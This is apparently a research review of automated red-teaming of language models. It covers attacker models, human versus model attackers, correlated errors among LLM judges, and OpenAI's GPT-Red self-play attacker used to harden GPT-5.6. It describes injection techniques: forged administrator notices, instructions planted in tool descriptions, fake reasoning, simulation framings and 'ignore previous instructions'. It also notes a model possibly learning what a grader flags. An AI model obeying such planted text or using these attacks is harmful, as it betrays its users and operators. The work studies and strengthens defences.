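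Training can bring very different attackers to similar success rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried three Qwen models as single-turn attackers against GPT-4.1. Before training, the models succeeded on 29%, 33% and 0.5% of HarmBench requests. After training, they succeeded on 69.5%, 79.5% and 71%, respectively. So an attacker that starts out weak can still catch up, as long as it succeeds occasionally. The three models may have learned different attacks, though, despite their similar final rates.

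*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared newer attackers (DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM-5.3 and two Gemini models) against Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Against Argon, attackers that were better at exploiting software vulnerabilities generally broke more scenarios within 150 attempts. Every attacker used the same prepared database of strategies, which makes their skill easier to compare but probably hides some differences in how they would otherwise attack.

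*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of treating the choice of attacker model as a setting to tune rather than a standard part of the evaluation. If a developer reports only the best attacker's result, readers can't tell whether the other attackers would have found anything else.

Attacks on another kind of target give better evidence that models differ in their habits. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models each attack a deliberately insecure server 100 times. The server ran a web shop, a remote login service and a file server. The instructions listed the web shop first and the file server last, yet GPT-4o-mini attacked the file server first in 82% of its runs and a Qwen coding model did so in 63%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started with web services. Gemini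 used only 48 distinct strategies, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 98, but it broke into all three services in 85 runs, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 56.

The comparison is imperfect because the models kept different amounts of their conversation history, Claude ran with a higher randomness setting, and an outage cut 39 of its runs short. A model's habits in breaking into servers may also have little to do with how it would try to persuade another model.

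### Attackers that refuse

If an attacker model refuses to write some attacks, the target is not tested against them. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes a jailbreaking system that plans attacks over many turns, reports this problem with most of the models tried as attackers. Llama-3.3-70B refused in two ways. Sometimes it refused openly and ignored the required output format, which stopped the program. At other times it followed the format but wrote no real attack, so the attacker and target had a long conversation with no jailbreak attempt.

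An attacker model's open refusal is easy to notice. But if the model quietly declines to attack, the target does nothing wrong and can look robust. If this happens nine times out of ten, a log of 200 attempts contains only about 20 real attacks.

Using a second attacker doesn't help if it refuses the same topics, and developers presumably train their models to refuse many of the same dangerous requests. Refusals also push researchers towards the same few permissive models. *ATTCK-R* ended up using only the Qwen-3 family. Tava, Yin and colleagues, Bullwinkel and colleagues, and AutoPI's comparison also used Qwen models as attackers. If these models share a tendency, it could affect a large part of the published evidence.

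Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it an effective attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a small Llama model whose refusals had been disabled, and it succeeded on only 14% of requests against GPT-4.1. Sometimes an attacker model's refusals can be overcome just by describing the task differently. Erdem told the models that they were doing an authorised security test, and every refusal in the 400 runs gave way after a single follow-up message. An earlier draft of that paper had counted Claude's failed connections as refusals, which shows why it is necessary to read the logs to find out what an attacker left untested.

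### Attacks that sound official

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that an attacking agent settled, without being told to, on presenting its instructions as though they came from an institution with authority. They built the agent and a set of simulated workplaces in 14 domains, from finance to medicine. The agent can plant text in emails, tool descriptions and other places. After each failure it receives feedback and tries again, for up to ten rounds. It settled on this style in the finance tests, where it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its practice target ran on GPT-5.1.

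The attacker had a library of more than 200 strategies and a record of what had worked before. An early success with an official-sounding attack could have led it to write more like it, even though nobody had asked for that style.

The researchers then tested other agents with attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5.1. The table gives success rates for attacks through planted text and attacks by the user.

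| Target in Chen and colleagues' tests | Finance, planted text | Finance, malicious user | All domains, planted text | All domains, malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 60.0% | 22.0% | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 51.5% | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.9% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

Planted attacks tuned on GPT-5.1 worked better on Google's Gemini than on that model's successors from OpenAI, perhaps because OpenAI fixed some of GPT-5.1's weaknesses in later versions. When the user was the attacker, attacks worked better on the later OpenAI models than on Gemini, so Gemini isn't simply the weaker model.

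The software around each model also differed. Gemini ran on Google's agent framework and the two GPT models on OpenAI's. When the researchers moved GPT-5.2 to another framework, the success rate of planted attacks in finance fell from 40.4% to 26.2%. That drop is almost as large as the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Tuning a second set of attacks on Gemini and trying them on the GPT models would show whether attacks transfer equally well in both directions.

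The attacks were least successful against Claude agents, although a Claude model had written them. This result does not support the idea that a model's attacks work especially well on its own family, but it is a weak test because the attacks had to beat GPT-5.1 to enter the benchmark. Panfilov and colleagues' grid would test the idea better because it pairs many attackers with targets from their own families.

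Choosing attacks by whether they beat one model can also make a benchmark miss attacks that work only on other models. *AgentRedBench* (2026) started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept the 215 in which an attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least partly succeeded while the researchers were writing them. It therefore leaves out any scenario that would have broken GPT or Gemini but not Haiku. The benchmark's attacker gets five attempts, but each scenario fixes the type of attack. When the target consistently refuses to act, the extra attempts mostly reword the same idea.

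### A shared habit or a shared weakness

There are two obvious explanations for why attackers converge on official-sounding attacks. Attackers may share a habit, perhaps because they learned from similar text and training. Or targets may share a weakness, in which case any competent attacker would discover that such attacks work. Both could be true, since an attacker could learn to write official notices, and a target to obey them, from text in which people obey such notices.

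How much agreement between evaluations should reassure a developer depends on why the attackers agree. They may all use official notices because the target really is weak to them, in which case the developer should fix that weakness. But if the attackers just share a habit, their agreement is weak evidence about the target, and they may all be neglecting the same alternatives.

If an attacker writes official-sounding attacks out of habit, it should write them before it receives any feedback and keep trying them against targets that ignore them. Attackers with other habits should write fewer of them, even against the same target. If a shared weakness is responsible, different attackers should start with different kinds of attack, then use official-sounding ones more when they work and less when they don't.

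In a hypothetical case, the grocer has two soup chatbots. One often obeys anything that looks like a notice from head office, and the other never does. Two attackers look for a way to get a cake recipe from each chatbot. These invented figures show what share of their later attacks would be written as head office notices under each explanation.

| Attacker and chatbot | If habit explains it | If weakness explains it |
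|---|---|---|
| Attacker A, obedient chatbot | 60% | 60% |
| Attacker A, resistant chatbot | 60% | 10% |
| Attacker B, obedient chatbot | 10% | 60% |
| Attacker B, resistant chatbot | 10% | 10% |

Attacker A against the obedient chatbot gives the same result in both columns, so that pairing alone can't distinguish the explanations. Most of the published evidence comes from pairings like this one. In AutoRISE, a Claude agent also wrote the institutional paperwork, and the target was again a GPT model. Yin and colleagues' small Qwen attacker claimed authority in almost all of its successful attacks, but it had been instructed to sound authoritative.

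Chen and colleagues found some evidence of a weakness that only certain targets share. In their finance tests, attacks planted in tool descriptions succeeded 47–55% of the time against GPT models on OpenAI's framework, compared with 1–4% for attacks planted elsewhere in the environment. The researchers think the agents treat tool descriptions as official documentation. Claude Opus 4.6 never followed instructions planted in tool descriptions. An experiment could give the same attacker both a GPT target and Opus from the start, and check whether it stops using official-sounding language against Opus.

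Other kinds of attack vary just as much between targets. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports that a family of formats called formal wrappers worked 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model. Formal wrappers were the most successful family across all the targets, so an evaluator looking only at the average might conclude that every model is vulnerable to them.

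A proper experiment would run every attacker against every target, with the same budget and no strategy library. Four attackers from different companies, four targets and ten runs per pair would take 160 searches. Ten runs per pair are justified because Tava's three runs with identical settings ended with very different mixtures of attacks. Two of the targets should be copies of one model, with one copy trained to ignore claims of authority and otherwise changed as little as possible. Any difference in how attackers behave against the two copies would then be hard to attribute to anything but that training.

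Each attacker would first write a few hundred attacks without any feedback, to measure its prior. Next, the experimenter would instruct every attacker to use each technique in turn against every target, as AutoPI does, to measure how well the technique works when it is tried. Finally, the attackers would search freely. An attacker has a blind spot if it rarely uses a technique in the free search that works well on demand. If a technique fails for every attacker on demand, the target is probably resistant to it.

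The experimenter would have to record failed attacks as well as successful ones, have people check some of the verdicts, and compare techniques using the same number of successful attacks from each attacker. Language models from different companies could still share a habit, so at least one group of attackers should be human.

### People and a search on the same defences

Panfilov and colleagues expect people to become less useful as attackers. They assign a person an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, and their formula predicts that an attacker with that score would succeed about 11% of the time against a target that scores 0.95. But a person with a low predicted success rate would still be valuable if they found weaknesses that language models miss.

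Nasr and colleagues made the most direct comparison between human and model attackers. More than 500 people entered a competition to plant prompt injections, and 29 of its scenarios were also given to an automated search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attacks. The targets included Gemini, GPT-5 and Meta-SecAlign models with various defences. At least one person broke each of the 29 scenarios, while the search broke 69% within 800 queries per scenario.

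This compared a crowd of people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75% of the scenarios, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. People also chose how much effort to put into each scenario.

Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would have helped the search, because results varied a lot between runs, but they didn't test this. Extra runs wouldn't help if the model never writes the kind of attack needed to break the remaining scenarios.

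The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and compares its actions across the two runs. With Llama-3.3-70B as the target, the search broke 76% of the scenarios protected by MELON. After the researchers gave the attacker MELON's paper and code, it quickly found a way to make the planted text behave differently in the second run, and success rose to 95%. The model could already write this kind of attack but didn't try it until it had that information. The competitors didn't know which defences they were facing and still produced 69 successful attacks against MELON.

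The study covers the kinds of attack in much less detail. Without specific guidance, the search tried encodings, several languages, computer code, poems and fake system logs. On a quick reading, the researchers saw no completely new strategy. They didn't sort the human attacks in the same way, so the paper doesn't show whether the crowd succeeded with different techniques or better versions of the same ones. The competition also rewarded short attacks, which would have discouraged some techniques.

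People and automated systems probably find different attacks. Panfilov and colleagues list several techniques that people discovered but automated systems didn't produce on their own, such as putting a request in the past tense or splitting it into pieces. They also note that people often miss the strange but effective strings that algorithms find. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

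### How independent people are

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger competition that does record what kinds of attack people tried. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user. The organisers disguised the models' names so that reputation wouldn't influence which ones people attacked. Overall, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, and the rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

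The researchers used language models to label the attempts with 27 strategies, averaging about four per attempt. People pretended to be an authority or the user in 41% of attempts. Those attempts succeeded 3.4% of the time, only slightly above average. The most successful strategy, planting fake reasoning for the agent to take as its own, worked 4.3% of the time but appeared in only 5% of attempts.

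Human attackers also like to sound official, and the tactic's success doesn't obviously explain why. This fits a habit better than a special weakness in the targets. However, the figures combine many targets, and an attempt that uses four strategies may succeed because of any of them. Language models may well have picked up the habit from text that people wrote.

People also rarely tried another language. Only 1,550 attempts (0.6%) used one, and about 29 of those succeeded. The search run by Nasr and colleagues tried several languages without a hint, so the grocer might have had a better chance of finding the Finnish weakness with a language model than with this crowd, depending on the model and on whether any Finnish speakers had entered.

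Dziemian and colleagues also found good evidence that targets share weaknesses. They collected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Apparently, an attack that defeats a robust model exploits a weakness most models share, while weaker models also have weaknesses of their own. The researchers reran each attack only once per model, and attacks often failed even when repeated on the model they had originally broken.

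A crowd has fewer independent attackers than entrants. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Suppose each entrant had an independent 1% chance of trying Finnish. The chance that nobody tried it would be below 1% with 464 serious entrants, but about 61% with 50. It would be higher still if those 50 had all learned from the same examples online. The researchers acknowledge that shared knowledge of existing techniques may have led people to similar attacks.

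The researchers also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. Nine people contributed to one group, but each of the other four came from a single person. In the largest group, one person told the agent that it was inside a simulation, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This was the most widely effective attack, yet only 3.4% of all attempts used a simulation, game or fictional setting.

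## Whether language models and automated judges make the same errors

Studies that swap one attacker model for another mostly report how often each succeeded, not whether they missed the same weaknesses. Researchers know more about whether different models give the same wrong answers. If they do, evaluations that use different models as attackers, or as judges of whether an attack worked, may be less independent than they seem.

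### Separating shared errors from accuracy

Two good models agree on most questions because both are usually right. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 10 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about one, so their results would match on 82%. If both are instead wrong on five questions, both are right on 85, and their results match on 90%. Shared errors are five times as common, but agreement is only eight percentage points higher.

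A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, this is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as they would if their errors were independent, and 1 means that they make errors on exactly the same items.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an equation that gives the rate of shared errors directly:

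p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.44, the formula gives the five shared errors in 100.

Models whose errors are more strongly correlated can still fail together less often, if they make fewer errors overall. Two weak models that each fail on 40% of questions, with an error correlation of 0.2, both fail on 21% of questions. For two strong models that each fail on 10%, with a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 6%. The strong models are still worse at catching each other's mistakes, because each repeats 64% of the other's errors, compared with 52% for the weak models.

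Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer a model gives, so two models that are always wrong but give different wrong answers get a perfect score. Goel and colleagues therefore designed CAPA, which takes the probability that two models choose the same option and subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong.

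### Developer, architecture and capability

Kim and colleagues analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random, the rates would be about 33% on Helm and 13% on Hugging Face. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably cluster on them too.

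On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often. On Helm, higher accuracy raised agreement by about 13 points, and sharing a company raised it by only about 2. So a developer who picks the most accurate model from each of several companies may end up with models that make fairly similar mistakes.

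Goel and colleagues tested whether more capable models are more similar by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Harder questions made models only slightly more alike, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture, Mamba, may not reduce similarity much.

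Gorbett and colleagues studied how this affects the choice of a second model to check the first. They gave true and false claims from five datasets to 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They measured how often two models accepted the same false claim, mainly using probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity.

With one type of probe, choosing the second model from another family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models got wrong fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Measuring the errors of a particular pair is therefore a better way to find two models with different errors than choosing models from different developers.

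Probes produced fewer shared errors than the models' own answers (9.1% compared with 13.3% when both accepted claims equally often) because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers, so looking inside the models didn't make the checks more independent.

Models' errors seem to agree even more strongly in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and leaving out questions that the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. These models are several generations behind the current ones.

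The figure also overstates how much the models had in common. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two forecasters who know nothing and always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because both errors change with the outcome. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from other work, so the comparison is rough.

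Spiro also found that, across five subject areas, the models' average biases had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT came out. Five data points are very few, but the result fits the idea that models pick up some of their habits from people, which is relevant to using people as independent attackers.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Judging an attack means answering a question about it, so findings about models' wrong answers apply fairly directly. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

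Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour similar models from other companies. They had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher it tended to score, even after they accounted for the models' accuracy. In red teaming, a target might output something it should withhold because it fails to detect the harm, and a similar judge might miss the same harm. Neither study tested this.

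*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested a panel of judges as a possible remedy. The judges chose the better of two replies in 400 pairs from a general benchmark and 300 from a safety dataset.

| Judges | Accuracy, general | Error correlation, general | Accuracy, safety | Error correlation, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
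| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

They convert the correlation into a number of independent judges with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. By this measure, the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are worth about 1.4 independent ones on either dataset. The number describes how much information the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be.

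Wrong reference labels may account for part of the 0.56 correlation on the general benchmark. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right appears to have made the same error. With judges that seem 92% accurate, mislabelling 3% of the pairs would produce a correlation of about 0.3 even if the judges' real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely affected their results, but they tested this on weaker judges, which make so many real mistakes that a few wrong labels would matter little. On the safety dataset, the three judges disagreed with the labels far more often, so a few wrong labels couldn't explain the correlation there. The judges might still all apply a different standard of safety from the people who wrote the labels.

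Errors were much less correlated between strong and weak judges. On the general benchmark, the average error correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was 0.07. Adding the five small models to six frontier judges made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The most accurate panel on that benchmark was still the three frontier judges, whose majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%.

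*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result with somewhat older models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas that of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Rewording the instructions had almost no effect, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

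Kohli also checked whether the judges failed only because some sentences are hard for people too. Difficulty, measured by disagreement among the 100 people, explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure. The judges' own tendencies could explain much of the rest, though sentences can presumably be hard for language models in ways that human disagreement doesn't capture. On the same kinds of task, panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent judges. Kohli estimated this by drawing labels at random from the pool, so the figure can't reflect habits that particular people share.

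Even a different type of judge may share a language model's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and "decision models", which are cheaper and faster.

### What a change of judge does to the success rate

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) compared different judges on the same attacks and replies. They ran Garak, an open-source scanner with large collections of attacks, against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, producing about 23,000 replies in 25 categories of attack. Every reply was scored by Garak's own judges, which mostly follow fixed rules such as looking for certain words, and by the language model Grok-4.1.

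The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six. In one category they differed on 97%, so a success rate for that category reflects the judge more than the target.

To see which verdicts were better, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the replies from the 22 unstable categories again. Garak's judges agreed with its verdicts 72% of the time, and Grok agreed 89% of the time. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, so it is a reasonable but imperfect reference. Grok's higher agreement may partly reflect errors it shares with GPT-5.2. Rules still did better in four categories. In one, Leak Replay, they agreed with GPT-5.2 88% of the time, compared with 64% for a majority vote of three language models.

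The main comparison is between rules and a language model, so it doesn't show how much success rates would change if a developer replaced one language-model judge with another. If the two judges shared many errors, the rate might stay the same and still be wrong.

### How a judge hides weaknesses and misdirects the search

Suppose the grocer's judge detects cake recipes by searching for English words such as "flour" and "bake". An attacker that tends to use foreign languages writes to the soup chatbot in Finnish and gets a complete recipe in the same language. The judge finds none of these words and records a failure. Every other attacker that uses this judge will get the same verdict if it tries Finnish.

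Using the same judge for two evaluations can greatly increase the share of weaknesses that both miss. Suppose the judge can't recognise success for 30% of the target's weaknesses, and each of two attackers triggers 80% of the weaknesses, independently of the other and of the judge. Each evaluation then misses 44% of the weaknesses. Both miss 33% if they share the judge, compared with 19% if they use two such judges whose failures are independent. With a shared judge, adding more attackers can't reduce the figure below 30%. If the two judges' errors were correlated, the figure would fall between 19% and 33%.

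If the developer keeps the replies, someone can judge them again later, as Erez and colleagues did. This would recover the Finnish recipe, but not the attacks that the search would have gone on to write if the first judge had scored that recipe as a success.

False positives cause a different problem, because a search involves many attempts and one misjudged reply is enough to record a success. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, and these mistakes are independent, a search of 200 attempts will record at least one success in 87% of test cases, even when the target is perfectly secure.

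*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that an automated judge's errors can change how attack methods rank. The researchers ran five methods against four open models, and people labelled 6,642 replies that the judge had flagged as harmful. One method, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request, had the highest success rate in one comparison but the lowest after correction for false positives.

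They then tested four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies from this collection, and the judges did little better than chance. The test was harder than ordinary use because the first judge had already filtered out the obvious refusals. The judges also tended to misjudge the same replies. Judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that every other judge got wrong, and a majority vote can't correct such shared errors.

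An attacker that learns from a judge's verdicts can also learn the judge's mistakes. If the grocer's judge counts any mention of flour as a success, it rewards stories about bakers whether or not they contain a recipe. Two different attackers trained with this judge could both learn to write such stories.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers some evidence that attack methods may have partly exploited the judge's errors. As the methods refined their prompts, people didn't consistently rate the replies flagged by the first judge as more harmful. But people rated only flagged replies. If refinement led to more of them, the number of truly harmful replies could have risen even if their share stayed the same. The study also can't show how many successful attacks the first judge missed, and those errors would hide weaknesses in the model being attacked.

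### From wrong answers to missed attacks

The evidence about judges carries over well to red teaming, because judging an attack and judging an answer are similar tasks. The evidence about attackers is much less direct, because a multiple-choice test gives every model the same questions and options, while an attacker has to come up with the attack on its own. A model might answer correctly that chatbots sometimes fail to follow their rules in other languages and still never write an attack in Finnish. Two models that get the same chemistry question wrong may also tend to use quite different attacks.

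So a correlation of 0.56 between judges isn't an estimate of the correlation between attackers' misses. Chance and feedback also affect a search more than a judgment, so even two copies of the same attacker may miss different things. The trend with capability may not carry over either. Stronger attackers might converge on the same favourite techniques, or they might be better at switching to others when those fail.

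Research on open-ended writing is probably more relevant. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks, responses from different language models resembled each other much more than responses from different people did. Kohli cites similar work by Jiang and others. If models also come up with similar ideas when they write attacks, they should miss some of the same ones, but these findings don't show how many.

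An experimenter could measure how often two attackers miss the same weaknesses. Suppose attackers A and B each miss 40 of a target's 100 confirmed weaknesses. If their misses were independent, they would share about 16. If they share 30, the correlation is 0.58. The experimenter should also run A twice. If those two runs also share about 30 misses, using B is no better than running A again. A group of people who also missed 40 but shared only 18 of them with A would be far more useful, because they would find 22 of the weaknesses A missed instead of 10.

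An incomplete list of weaknesses can still show the minimum number that two attackers both missed, because any confirmed weakness that a third attacker finds and they don't is certainly a shared miss. The six techniques that only AutoPI reached are examples. Gorbett and colleagues use a similar method for claims, asking each model about both "x is larger than y" and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about at least one, so two models that accept both certainly share an error, even if nobody knows the right answer.

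People should also check some of the replies scored as failures. If the same judge scores both attackers, it could record that both missed the Finnish weakness when both had found it.

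## How AI developers test their own models, and what their tests share

Overlap between evaluations matters most when a company is deciding whether to release a model. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker it had used both to train and to test GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it into GPT-Red using about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. They say this is the largest published training run of its kind devoted to safety.

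### How GPT-Red learned to attack

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders train against each other. The researchers pause a defender partway through an ordinary task, such as searching the web. They give GPT-Red a harmful goal and one place to write, such as a search result. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, reads the responses and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender then resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the task.

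In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared self-play with training a defender against a fixed attacker. Self-play produced the most robust defender, even when the fixed attacker could also revise its drafts.

Early in training, GPT-Red told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later it planted text that resembled the defender's own reasoning, which the defender mistook for its own and acted on. A set of these attacks worked about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Another research group discovered the same trick around the same time, and people in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues also used it. These attackers had quite different backgrounds, so if they found the trick independently, that suggests many models share the weakness.

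In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. This was also more likely when the defender didn't learn. In Tava's much smaller experiments, training the defender only delayed the loss of variety, so the number of defenders may matter more than whether they learn.

Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of several defenders by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen models. They then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so the attacker had apparently learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

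This is only indirect evidence of variety. Two attacks can use the same basic trick and still fail on each other's targets because they differ in a detail. The researchers didn't report how many techniques the attacker used against nine defenders or against one. The full version of GPT-Red trained against a group of OpenAI's past models, and successive models from one company may well have fewer distinct weaknesses than models from several companies.

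### GPT-Red against people

The researchers then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. These scenarios and their goals differed from the ones in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the system succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

In Nasr and colleagues' study, people broke more scenarios than the automated search did. This seems to be the opposite result, but the study counted a scenario as broken if anyone in the crowd succeeded. The 13% seems to be an average over human-written attacks, so it describes a typical attack rather than everything the crowd could do. GPT-Red could also practise on the target before submitting anything. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people without that access and much better with it.

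GPT-Red's training made the most difference on hard cases. In a separate test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another costly item and offer it at the same price, and cancel a customer's order. GPT-Red forged data to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Many other attackers also favour this official-sounding style, though GPT-Red may have used it here because it was the obvious way to attack this system.

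Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. This could be true even if GPT-Red succeeds much more often than people do. They could check whether any person broke the scenarios that GPT-Red failed to break, and with what technique.

### How independent the tests of GPT-5.6 were

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested it in several ways. Some of these tests relied more on GPT-Red than others.

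| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacker | What the model hadn't trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | The settings | 0.05% of attacks succeeded |
| Planted text held back from training | GPT-Red | The strongest attacks, some datasets and all coding-agent tasks | The model resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| A new search in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | The scenarios | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
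| A replay of attacks from the competition | People | The scenarios and the human attacks | No attacks succeeded |

The 0.05% failure rate, or one failure in 2,000 attacks, is the most impressive result but also the least independent, because GPT-5.6 had trained with the attacker, GPT-Red. The result shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks, even in unfamiliar settings, but not how it would handle a kind of attack that GPT-Red rarely writes.

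GPT-5.6 did much worse on the held-back attacks than on the direct injections, partly because the researchers had picked some of the held-back attacks for their strength. They measured how often each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks worked against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each type of task out of training, along with every task for coding agents. They note that ambiguous cases and grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some of the tests.

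Holding some attacks back from training checks whether the model has merely memorised its training examples. It doesn't test the model on kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries, because GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and the held-out ones. For example, if GPT-Red never wrote a Finnish message to the soup chatbot, neither set would contain one.

In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red searched for new attacks on GPT-5.6, so it could adapt to the model. The success rate of under 4% is an average over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, ten attempts at each scenario would break about a third of them, though the true share would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. The test left out the other protections that OpenAI puts around its models, which make a real attack harder.

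The replay is the most independent test in the table because people wrote its attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them after the researchers corrected one grading error. But the competitors had written the attacks for earlier models and couldn't adjust them to GPT-5.6, and Nasr and colleagues' tuned attacks showed how little such a fixed list can reveal. The replay is also the only test in the table with attackers other than GPT-Red, so all the adaptive tests relied on GPT-Red.

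OpenAI also used six sets of direct injections to compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1. Its own automated attackers produced five of the sets, and the sixth comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people try to get past each other's defences. GPT-5.6 did better on all six, and resistance to the fake-reasoning attacks rose from 5.2% to 95.9%.

One of the five sets contains short attacks that exploit ambiguous rules or flaws in the grading. In one example the researchers give, the target's instructions ban emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader marks the Chinese characters as a violation. A better score on this set may therefore partly mean that the model has learned what the grader marks as a violation.

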